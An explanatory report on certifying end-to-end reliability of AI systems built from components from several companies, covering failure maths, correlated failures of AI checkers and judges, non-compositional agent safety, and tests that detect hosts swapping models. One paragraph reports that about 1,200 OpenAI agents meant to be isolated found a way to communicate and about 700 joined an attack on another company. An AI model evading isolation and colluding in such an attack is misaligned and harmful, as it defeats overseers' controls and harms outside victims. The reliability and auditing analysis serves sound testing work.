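# Third-party testing of end-to-end reliability in multi-component AI systems

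## What is a multi-component AI system, and what would certifying it mean?

A multi-component AI system is a product that combines a trained model with other software, such as a search service that fetches documents, tools that carry out actions, filters that block unwanted text, and the program that connects them. Researchers often call such products compound AI systems. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) uses that name for large language models (models that read and write text) combined with retrievers, agents, tools and orchestrators. A component is any part that someone can change or replace separately. The chain is all the components that act between a user's request and the system's final answer or action.

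Members of the public mostly use AI models as part of a chain of components, which usually come from several companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, starting from 36 large model developers, and found about 9,700 organisations linked by supply, investment, partnership or similar ties. Many of these ties don't involve supplying a component for a product, so the figure shows how spread out the industry is, not how long a typical chain is. The model layer is much more concentrated. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents (AI systems that take actions as well as answering) and found that nearly all of them relied on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini). Only four of the 30 came with safety evaluations specific to the agent.

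### A bank's agent for disputed payments

Suppose a bank buys an agent that handles disputed card payments. A customer writes that a shop has charged her twice. The application code passes her message through a safety filter, then queries a document search service for the card network's rules and the bank's refund policy. It combines the message, the retrieved passages and a set of instructions into one prompt and sends it to a language model running on a hosting company's machines. The model outputs a proposed action, which may be to refund a given amount, ask for a receipt, or hand the case to staff. If the action is a refund, the code calls a payments tool to move the money. The safety filter checks the closing message before the customer reads it.

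A different company owns each of the six parts. The provider is the company that sells the finished product under its own name, and it wrote only the application code. The other five are its suppliers, whose components it uses but does not control. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the product in its own work. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) makes similar distinctions, though it separates producers, who develop models and components, from partners, who sell services such as integration or data.

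| Component | Owner | Who can see inside it | Who can change it | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Model company | Model company; everyone else sees only inputs and outputs | Model company; the provider chooses among the versions on offer | Model company in full; the provider by sending prompts |
| Hosting | Hosting company | Hosting company | Hosting company; the provider picks some settings | Hosting company; the provider by measuring answers, delays and outages |
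| Document search | Search company | Search company for the ranking method; provider and bank for the documents they loaded | Search company for the method; bank for its own documents | Search company; provider and bank with queries whose right answer they know |
| Payments tool | Payments company | Payments company; the provider reads a description of the commands | Payments company | Payments company; the provider in a practice environment where no money moves |
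| Safety filter | Filter company | Filter company; the provider sees which messages it blocks | Filter company; the provider sets how strict it is | Filter company; the provider with sample messages |
| Application code | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider in full; the bank only through the finished product |

Contracts differ, and a provider that ran a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on its own machines would control most of the first two rows. In the arrangement above, no company can see into every row. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an upstream change can break a downstream product whose owner cannot reverse the change.

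### Reliability as a probability

The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability as the probability that a program runs without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts this definition to language models by counting tasks instead of hours. The end-to-end reliability of a chain of components is the probability that the whole chain does what it should on a task drawn from real use, under stated conditions.

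The mix of inputs in real use is called the operational profile. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, describe it as the inputs a program receives and their relative frequencies. For the bank's agent, it would include how many disputes concern double charges and how many concern parcels that never arrived, what languages they are in, and what paperwork is attached.

The profile enters the calculation directly. Sort the disputes into k kinds. Let p₁ be the share of disputes that belong to the first kind and f₁ the probability that the chain fails on one of them, and so on up to the k-th kind. The probability of failure on the next dispute is then

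F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₖfₖ

and the reliability is 1 − F. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use the same weighted sum for systems built from several language-model agents.

Suppose the agent mishandles 1% of double charges and 10% of disputes over undelivered goods (both figures are invented). In an ordinary month, 80% of disputes are double charges and the rest are undelivered goods, so F is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. If failures are independent, the agent has only about a 6% chance of getting through 100 disputes without one. Then a large online shop goes bankrupt, and undelivered goods make up 70% of the disputes. F rises to 7.3%, although no component has changed. The same agent can be anywhere from 90% to 99% reliable depending on the mix, so a provider that advertises "97% reliable" without stating the mix has told the bank almost nothing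 about how reliable the agent will be on the bank's own disputes.

The effect also appears in real models. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave GPT-4o two sets of reading questions. It answered 90.9% of the yes/no questions correctly but only 55.2% of the high-school-level multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. For a user whose questions were nine-tenths yes/no, the two models would be nearly equal, at about 87% and 89%. If nine-tenths were multiple-choice instead, GPT-4o would score about 59% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 85%. The tests date from 2025 and the mixes are hypothetical, but the same arithmetic applies to any system whose failure rate varies with the task.

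A usable claim needs more than a profile. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) calls for a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence, stated together. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) works through a case similar to the bank's, in which a customer-support system answers billing questions but cannot move money. The claim covers one billing-dispute conversation between a customer from a specified population and one version of the service. The tester accepts the service only if the evidence shows, with 95% confidence, that the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%. Serious failures might include materially wrong billing guidance, disclosure of private account details, or a false report that the problem is solved.

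The 2.5% is only illustrative, and its meaning depends on how the claim's terms are defined. If handing a case to staff counts as success, an agent that hands over every case scores 100%, so Zhao wants the claim to state whether escalation is acceptable. Somebody must also judge each outcome, using a procedure that testers call the oracle, and a flawed oracle can miss failures or report false ones. The "version" means the whole configuration, including the model, its instructions, retrieval, filters, permissions and routing. For the bank, that includes components from all six companies.

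### Capability, security and safety

Capability is what a system can do, and developers usually report it as a score on a benchmark, a fixed public set of tasks. These tasks are often deliberately hard, seldom match a particular customer's mix of tasks, and tend to test the model alone. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), warns that a model with a strong leaderboard score may still fail once a company combines it with its own data, filters and search. The kind of failure changes too. A model that makes up a historical fact on a benchmark may make up a refund policy or pay out the wrong refund in a customer-service product.

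Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure accuracy and reliability separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, through two sets of tasks, with five attempts at each task. The newer models were substantially more accurate but only slightly more reliable, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it consistently. In the set that simulates airline customer service, with refunds and booking changes, the most common violation across all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount, the kind of error a bank would worry about.

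That evidence is fairly limited for the bank's purposes. The customer-service set had only 26 tasks after the researchers removed the faulty ones, they tested each set with a single scaffold (the program that gives a model instructions, memory and tools and runs it step by step), and stronger models have come out since. Their measure also differs from end-to-end reliability. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency separately from success, so an agent that fails the same tasks on every attempt counts as perfectly consistent, even though no bank would call it reliable.

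Security is separate from reliability because an attacker chooses the inputs. A fraudster who hides instructions in an uploaded receipt is looking for a rare input that makes the chain fail, and will reuse it once it works. The frequency of such receipts last year is therefore a poor guide to their frequency next year. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that security analysis normally starts from an explicit threat model, whereas an assessor can study reliability in a setting without malice. A sound reliability figure for the bank's agent would not show how well it resists attack.

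Safety concerns the harm that failures cause. An agent that often gives up and passes the case to staff is unreliable but fairly safe, while one that empties a customer's account once in a million cases may be very reliable and still not safe enough to use.

### Testing, auditing and certifying

Evaluation is the broadest term. Xia and Zhu use it for any assessment against criteria, whether or not the assessor runs the system, and reserve testing for assessments that involve running it on selected cases. Some tests are designed to find faults so that engineers can repair them, and these tend to use hard or suspicious cases. Others are designed to estimate how often the system will fail in use, so their cases have to follow the operational profile, or the tester has to correct for the difference.

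The number of faults in a system is a poor measure of how often it will fail. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults belonged to a class that surfaced, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2.

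*Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, provides the standard vocabulary for audits, certification and accreditation. It defines an audit as gathering information about something and judging how far it meets requirements stated beforehand, for example in a regulation or technical standard. An auditor could examine how the provider approves new model versions without sending the agent any disputes. An attestation is a statement, made after reviewing the evidence, that the thing meets its requirements. It is called a declaration if the maker issues it and a certification if an independent body does. Accreditation applies to the assessors: an authoritative body attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. A laboratory's accreditation is therefore not evidence that the bank's agent works. None of these statements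 is by itself a legal guarantee.

The same vocabulary also classifies testing by who does it. First-party testing is done by the maker, second-party testing by the customer, and third-party testing by a body that does not make, sell or buy the system. The provider's own tests of the dispute agent are first-party, and the bank's trial before purchase is second-party. Tests by a consultancy that works for the provider and under its control are also first-party. The model company could not be the third party either, because it makes one of the components. Sources differ on how to classify regulators. ISO/IEC list them among the second parties, as representatives of users' interests, while NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics*, a guide from the US standards agency, gives government a separate role.

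Under the strict definitions, a provider cannot certify its own product; it can only make a declaration about it. In the looser, everyday sense of certifying, it is an open question whether a provider can truthfully vouch for the behaviour of a whole chain when it controls one component out of six, and whether an independent tester would do better. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US telecommunications and information agency, gives reasons on both sides. Companies that assess themselves have better access to the relevant material, and in 2024 their methods were more mature than those of outsiders. But they may also be more lenient, and one respondent to the agency called it "a clear conflict of interest" to let developers certify their own software. This comparison assumes that the company can see its whole product, whereas the provider of the bank's agent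 is an outsider to five of the six components.

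## Why can parts that pass their own tests fail together?

Suppose each of the six components in the bank's dispute agent works correctly on 99% of disputes. The agent handles a dispute correctly only if all six work, an arrangement engineers call a series system. If the failures are independent, so that one component's failure doesn't change the chance of another's, the probabilities multiply and the agent's reliability is 0.99⁶, or about 94.1%. The agent therefore fails on about one dispute in 17, even though each component fails on only one in 100. Repeated calls lower reliability further. An agent that makes 20 calls to such components during one dispute would get through all of them only about 82% of the time.

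Real components don't fail independently, but in a series system this matters less than one might expect. Write f₁ to f₆ for the components' failure rates. The chain fails on a dispute if at least one component does. Its failure rate can't exceed the sum of the six rates, because the sum counts every failed dispute at least once. It can't be lower than the largest of the six either, because the chain fails whenever that component fails. The reliability R therefore satisfies

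1 − (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₆) ≤ R ≤ 1 − max(f₁, …, f₆)

If each of the six components fails on 1% of disputes, end-to-end reliability R lies between 94% and 99%. It is 94% if no two components ever fail on the same dispute, and 99% if all six always fail together. If the components fail independently, R is very close to 94%. Overlap raises R because six failures on the same dispute spoil only one dispute instead of six.

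Even the lower bound may be too optimistic, because the 99% figures come from the suppliers' own tests, and the inputs in those tests may differ from the inputs inside the chain. A filter company might test its filter on messages that people typed, but in the bank's agent the filter also checks text that a model wrote. The mix of inputs a component receives depends on what the components before it produce, so a new model version can make the filter less reliable even if the filter itself hasn't changed.

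A chain can also fail when every component meets its specification. Suppose the model proposes a refund of 40, meaning dollars, but the payments tool takes amounts in cents, so the customer receives 40 cents. Both components met their specifications, so neither company's tests would reveal a fault. Let s be the probability that every component meets its specification on a dispute, and t the probability that the chain then produces the right result. If no component corrects another's mistakes, the chain's reliability is R = s × t. Component tests bound s but don't measure t. With s at 94% and t at 95%, the chain is about 89% reliable, below the bound that the component figures seemed to guarantee.

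### Why a second check adds less than it should

Components can also correct each other's mistakes, which is the reason for having a safety filter. This protection is weaker when the components miss the same mistakes. Suppose two checkers review every proposed refund and each misses 5% of the wrong ones. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which is 25 of every 10,000 wrong refunds.

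Now suppose that a fifth of each checker's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a misleading sentence in the refund policy. A fifth of 5% is 1%, and those errors pass both checkers. The remaining 4% are independent misses, so both checkers miss a further 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%. The total is 1.16%, or 116 wrong refunds in 10,000, more than four times as many as if all misses were independent.

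Engineers call the simultaneous failure of several components for one shared reason a common-cause failure. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that are of this kind, 0.2 in the example. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply it to AI systems that check other AI systems. If each of n checkers misses a proportion p of errors, the proportion that gets past all of them is approximately

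βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Adding checkers shrinks only the second term. The first is a floor that no number of similar checkers can lower.

| β | Two checkers miss | Three checkers miss | Any number miss at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.48% | 0.26% | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 1.16% | 1.01% | 1% |
| 0.46 | 2.37% | 2.30% | 2.3% |

The values 0.05 and 0.46 come from Ghanem and Al-Bander's comparison of conventional engineering with AI. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, lists expected beta factors of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for redundant electronics that are deliberately designed to differ. For a panel of nine language models that judged other models' outputs, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate about 0.46. They assumed a 10% miss rate and treat the result as an upper bound. It is only a rough guide to how checkers in a product would behave,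 partly because the judges were not auditing anything.

Two checkers can fail together even if they share no components. Suppose 10% of wrong refunds are hard to spot, and each checker misses half of those and none of the others, so each misses 5% overall. If their misses on the hard cases are independent, both miss a quarter of those cases, or 2.5% of all wrong refunds. That is ten times the 0.25% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates, because the same cases are hard for both checkers. Adding more checkers helps, but slowly. A third lowers the figure to 1.25%.

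### Programs written separately, with the same mistakes

The best-known test of whether failures are independent was done on ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The system should be very reliable if the separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

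Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126 inputs (a figure implied by Knight and Leveson's test statistic). On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

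Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the second point can be either between the other two or on one side of both. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that debugging and testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the second explanation is right, testing and debugging components until they pass improves each one but makes its remaining failures more likely to coincide with those of the others.

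Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment used programs of at most about 1,000 lines that all solved the same problem, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that calculations assuming independent failures can overstate the benefit of voting, not that voting is useless. They also pointed out that many faults in large systems occur in the connections between components, which their experiment did not cover. A follow-up by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop the software would do little to reduce correlated failures.

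Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 models between them and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case entry test. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. Most of these shared failures came from one geometrical mistake, made by programs from different vendors and in different languages. Of the pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

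Voting still helped on average. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer, the mean number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. But more than half of the original mean came from a single bad program with 10,469 failures, which any two good programs can outvote. About a third of the groups still failed, on roughly 416 inputs each on average, almost the same as the 419 inputs on which programs within each language failed together. This suggests that voting mostly removed the isolated mistakes but not the shared one.

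### One model behind several components

Components that run on the same model share its weights, and therefore its gaps and tendencies, from the start. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. It compared the improvement from majority voting with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the expected improvement, but the figure fell below 30% when all the programs in a group came from one model. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

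Language models that judge text have the same problem. The usual way to express it is as a number of effective votes, meaning how many fully independent judges would carry as much information as the panel. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which can never exceed 1/ρ however many judges join. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges had 2.18 effective votes, and all nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports about 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations used to check product labels for online shops. The average correlation there was 0.53 between judges from one model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, an unlimited panel from one family would have fewer than two effective votes, and an unlimited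 panel in which every judge came from a different family would have about three.

Using different vendors therefore gives the bank some protection, but not much, and the number of suppliers is a poor guide to the number of independent checks. The model company and the filter company are separate businesses, but the filter may itself be a language model from the same family as the model it is supposed to check. Nearly all widely used agents depend on three model families, so this could easily happen without the bank knowing.

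### Safe agents that are unsafe together

If one part uses dollars and another uses cents, somebody could correct the mismatch. But *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that a combination of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe and works exactly as intended.

The proof treats an AI system as a set of capabilities, such as reading customer files or sending email, with rules for gaining more. Each rule lists some capabilities and what else a system with all of them can do. The closure of a set is the result of applying the rules to it until they add nothing new. A set counts as safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

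The counterexample needs three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden, and a single rule:

u₁ and u₂ together give f

Agent A has only u₁, so the rule doesn't apply. A's closure is just u₁, and A is safe. Agent B has only u₂ and is safe for the same reason. Together they have u₁ and u₂, so the rule applies and they reach f. At the bank, u₁ might be reading customers' card details, u₂ sending messages to outside addresses, and f leaking card details. No test of either agent alone would find a leak, because neither agent can cause one on its own.

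Two agents can together reach something that neither can reach alone only if some rule needs more than one capability at once. If every rule needed only one, checking the agents separately would be enough.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is deliberately simple and that the underlying observation is not new. Logicians know the same structure from systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine harmless-looking permissions. Spera says the new contributions are the application to AI agents and results on how hard the problem is to compute. Spera also has a commercial interest, since the author's company, Minerva CQ, has a provisional patent pending on the methods.

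Spera examined 900 sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks to find out how often joint requirements occur in practice. In 383 of them (42.6%), at least one step needed several earlier results at once. These were ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a flight and a hotel before issuing an itinerary, not safety incidents. An automated rule identified many of them, and replication on two further benchmarks was still pending. The 42.6% figure suggests that the structure behind the counterexample is common, but it doesn't measure how often such a combination leads to something forbidden.

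METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on another company. Together they achieved things that none of them could have achieved alone, so tests of single agents would not have shown what the group could do.

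### The same agents in a different order

Even when the agents and their permissions stay the same, the result can depend on how a designer connects them. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) set up a loan committee of four agents acting as regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. All four ran on the same model with fixed instructions. Each agent read the application and the opinions of the agents before it, and the last one decided. They ran the same 5,760 invented loan applications through the committee repeatedly, changing the order of the agents.

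| Model | Orders tried | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

Changing only the order in which the agents spoke moved the approval rate by 59 percentage points with the smallest model and by about 21 with the larger ones. Approval rates tended to be lower when the risk manager spoke first and higher when the data scientist did. For any one model, testing the four agents separately would have given the same results regardless of the order the committee used.

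The effect of order disappears if the four agents decide separately and a fifth call to the model combines their opinions, but this arrangement can fail in a different way. With the small model, it approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores, which makes the committee useless to a lender. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it still distinguished between applicants, approving about 75% of those with low scores and 90% of those with high scores.

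Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of agents determines safety and that larger models make the problem worse. Their results support the first claim better than the second. The larger models agreed with each other almost all the time, so later agents hardly ever corrected an earlier error. But results varied much less between orders than they did with the small model, and the near-universal approval disappeared. The applications were synthetic and the models are old by late-2026 standards, so the size of the effect in current products is unknown. It seems safe to conclude only that test results for one arrangement don't carry over to another without a new test.

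### Why the cause is hard to find

When a chain of components fails, tests of the model and the finished product can both leave the cause unclear. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, explain this as a "cascade", in which each component's output changes what the next one does and the effects build up.

One example is a mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its employees. An employee writes that she is feeling overwhelmed, and a database adds her recent messages about deadlines and working late. An outside service classifies the combined text as a crisis, which triggers the company's crisis plan. A language model receives the plan and writes a reply suited to an emergency. A passing remark about stress has now become a formal report about the employee. The database found relevant messages, and the model followed the plan. The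 classification was arguably wrong, but it might not have been made without the extra messages, and it would have done no harm if the company had not connected it to an automatic report.

Neumann and Singh identify three properties of AI supply chains that make such cases hard to trace:

- **Non-modularity.** Components affect each other through loops, repeated calls and conditions, so their effects blend. Neumann and Singh use the image of a soup, where it can be impossible to pick out the ingredient that spoiled the taste, and where the fault may lie in the combination.
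- **Opacity.** Each company can usually see only the components it manages. Downloadable model weights help only in part, because the software around the model can remain hidden.
- **Dynamism.** The path through the chain can change with each request. An agent may even choose its tools while it is running, so that two customers with similar complaints in effect use different systems.

A test of the language model alone would miss the chatbot's failure, because it depends on the database, the classifier and the crisis plan. A black-box test of the whole application, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, could show that a harmless message led to a formal report. It would not show whether the database, the classifier or the plan caused the report, and it could miss failures that occur only under conditions the tester didn't think of.

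Neumann and Singh argue from concepts and examples and do not measure how often cascades occur. Their objection to black-box tests also concerns explanation more than measurement. To estimate how often the dispute agent fails, the bank needs a representative sample of disputes and a reliable way to judge the outcomes, but it doesn't need to know why each failure happened. The cause matters afterwards, when somebody has to decide which of six companies should fix the problem and whether the measured failure rate still applies once one of them has changed its component.

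### When composition works

Engineers do build dependable systems from separately tested parts. This works when the interfaces are fixed, each part's assumptions about the others are explicit, and somebody checks that those assumptions hold in the finished system. Computer scientists have formal methods for this, including assume-guarantee reasoning, which specifies how a part will behave if its surroundings meet stated conditions. Checking the assumptions matters as much as stating them. Boeing, for example, made mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction in the 737 MAX.

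Spera's framework includes a version of this reply. Testers can check whether several agents are safe together by pooling their capabilities and computing the closure of the combined set, which takes time proportional to the size of the rule list. They can also compile a list of the smallest dangerous combinations and compare each new group of agents with it. Compiling a complete list can be very slow for large systems, but checking a group against it is quick. The framework therefore supports testing the combination when testing each component separately is not enough. Its main limitation is that it can find only dangers that follow from rules somebody has written down. If the list wrongly shows that two agents cannot communicate, the method may classify them as safe when they are not.

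Designers can also reduce common-cause failures by choosing checks that share as little as possible with what they check. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend pairing models from different vendors with a deterministic check, meaning ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input. Such code shares no training data or weights with a language model, but both may still go wrong if they read the same faulty record. The person who wrote the check may also have misunderstood the policy in the same way as the person who wrote the model's instructions.

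Another approach is to stop when two components disagree, as long as stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much, because the crew could still land without it. On Swedish railways, signals turned red when two programs gave different results. The bank could likewise send a dispute to staff whenever two checkers disagree. This gives staff more work, and it doesn't help when both checkers make the same mistake.

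Some properties of the dispute agent can be reliably established from the properties of its parts. Suppose the provider's application code rejects any refund larger than what remains of the original charge after earlier refunds. Then no customer can get back more than she paid, no matter which model proposes the refund or how badly it reasons. This holds as long as that check is correct, the payments company reports charges and earlier refunds accurately and in the expected units, and every refund has to pass through the provider's code.

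The rule guarantees only that a refund stays within the limit, not that the customer deserves it. To judge that, the model must interpret the customer's story and the bank's policy, and a fixed output format does not make its interpretation correct. Even the guarantee about the limit depends partly on the payments company. The provider can inspect its own rule and send test refunds through the payments tool, but it cannot inspect the tool's internals or stop the payments company from changing what a field means.

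## What can a provider certify about parts it does not control?

The provider of the bank's dispute agent can test its suppliers' five components by using them, but the results describe them only as they were on the day of the test. Whether the provider can certify anything longer-lasting depends on how often the components change and whether it would notice. Most of the evidence concerns language models, because researchers can buy access to them and measure them from outside.

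### How hosted models differ and change

The company hosting a model chooses the inference engine (the program that runs the weights to produce text), the numerical precision of the weights, and how to spread requests over many machines. Any of these can differ from what the provider tested, so the model name in a request doesn't fully identify the system that produces the answer.

| What differs | Why a host might do it | What the customer gets |
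|---|---|---|
| Inference engine or hardware | Speed, or a routine software update | The same weights with slightly different word probabilities, and sometimes a bug |
| Precision | Rounding the weights saves memory and money | A copy that is usually a little weaker |
| Mixed routing | Heavy demand, or lower costs | The right model on some requests and another on the rest |
| Substitution | Retirement of an old model, lower costs, or fraud | A different model on every request |

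*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens using hourly queries to 189 endpoints, each an address where one company serves one model. Over more than four months, the queries detected 37 probable changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 58% chance of changing at least once in a year. Rates varied widely by company. Fireworks had nine changes in 4.1 endpoint-years of tracking, and OpenAI had none in 6.9. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability.

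None of the four companies that the researchers asked confirmed a change. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The 37 statistical detections therefore cannot be checked against an independent record.

A second project, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. The host's public changelog explained one of them. Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one, so an application that kept using the old name got answers from the new model. Together AI had announced the change, but a provider that didn't read the changelog would have missed it.

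Sometimes a supplier doesn't know that its own component has gotten worse. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's serving infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before the company found them, so a contract requiring notice of every change would not have helped. At the worst point, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model.

Hosts of the same model also differ from each other at any given moment. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that all six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model differed measurably from DeepSeek's own service.

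The worst cases come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 endpoints at three "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. Eleven endpoints failed a test of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A bank's provider is unlikely to buy from such a company knowingly, but one of its suppliers might.

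A host can differ measurably from the official service without giving worse results. Wu and colleagues found little relation between a host's distance from the official service and its score on hard science questions. But one host was unusually erratic from run to run, and its success rate on command-line tasks fell from 83% on the tasks with the least exposure to the model to 14% on those with the most. An agent that makes many model calls has more chances to get a bad response. The result is only suggestive because it comes from one host, timeouts and tool problems could also explain it, and the researchers ran the two measurements at different times.

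### How outsiders detect a difference

The simplest check is to run a benchmark on the hosted model and compare the score with the published one. This catches crude substitutions but not subtle ones. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of several models to 8 bits and retested them. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge benchmark before and 77.8% after, and a tester would need many repetitions to establish a gap that small. A host that doesn't disclose its temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are, can also blame a low score on that setting.

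Gao and colleagues compare distributions of answers instead of scores. The tester sends 25 prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, about ten times each, and counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or piece of a word) in the same position. If the host runs the right model, its answers should resemble the trusted copy's answers as closely as the trusted copy's answers resemble each other. The tester then shuffles the two sets of answers together many times and recalculates the gap between them to learn how large a gap chance would produce. In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median probability of detecting a rounded or watermarked model was 77%.

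Mixed routing defeats the test fairly easily. When Cai and colleagues took only 20% of the answers from an 8-bit copy, the test flagged the host about as often as it would flag an honest one.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the host 100 ordinary user prompts, once each. For each prompt, the tester generates 100 answers on a trusted copy of the model, scores all the answers by how predictable their words are to that copy, and notes where the host's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the ranks over the 100 prompts should be spread evenly. Averaged over every level of mixing, from no substituted answers to all of them, the detection rate was 86% to 90% for hidden instructions that disable a model's safety training, 39% to 64% for 4-bit copies, and 5% to 13% for 8-bit copies. The rate for 8-bit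 copies is hardly better than the false-alarm rate.

Both tests require a trusted copy, and customers can't get one of a closed model such as GPT or Claude. They can still compare the model with its earlier behaviour. Log probability tracking, the method behind the 189-endpoint study, sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output along with the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. A lasting shift in those probabilities means something has changed. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions. The checks were also slightly better than the questions at telling altered models from unaltered ones. But only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many hosts, returned the probabilities.

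The method in the 53-endpoint study needs only text. It searches for prompts on which the model's two likeliest first words are almost exactly tied. With randomness set to zero, even a tiny change to the weights breaks the near-tie, and one of the two words stops appearing. The researchers found such prompts for about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. Neither form of tracking can show what changed, whether the answers got worse, or whether the model was the right one to begin with.

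*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a newer kind of audit in which the auditor fixes the number of queries before contacting the suspect host. IRIS asks an endpoint for random digits or strings. Each language model deviates from randomness in its own way, so its output works as a fingerprint. The auditor chooses the number of queries by running a small pilot on known models to measure how quickly the evidence accumulates. With 80 queries, IRIS had an average 85% probability of detecting a host that sent 30% of requests to another model, at a false-alarm rate of 1.7%.

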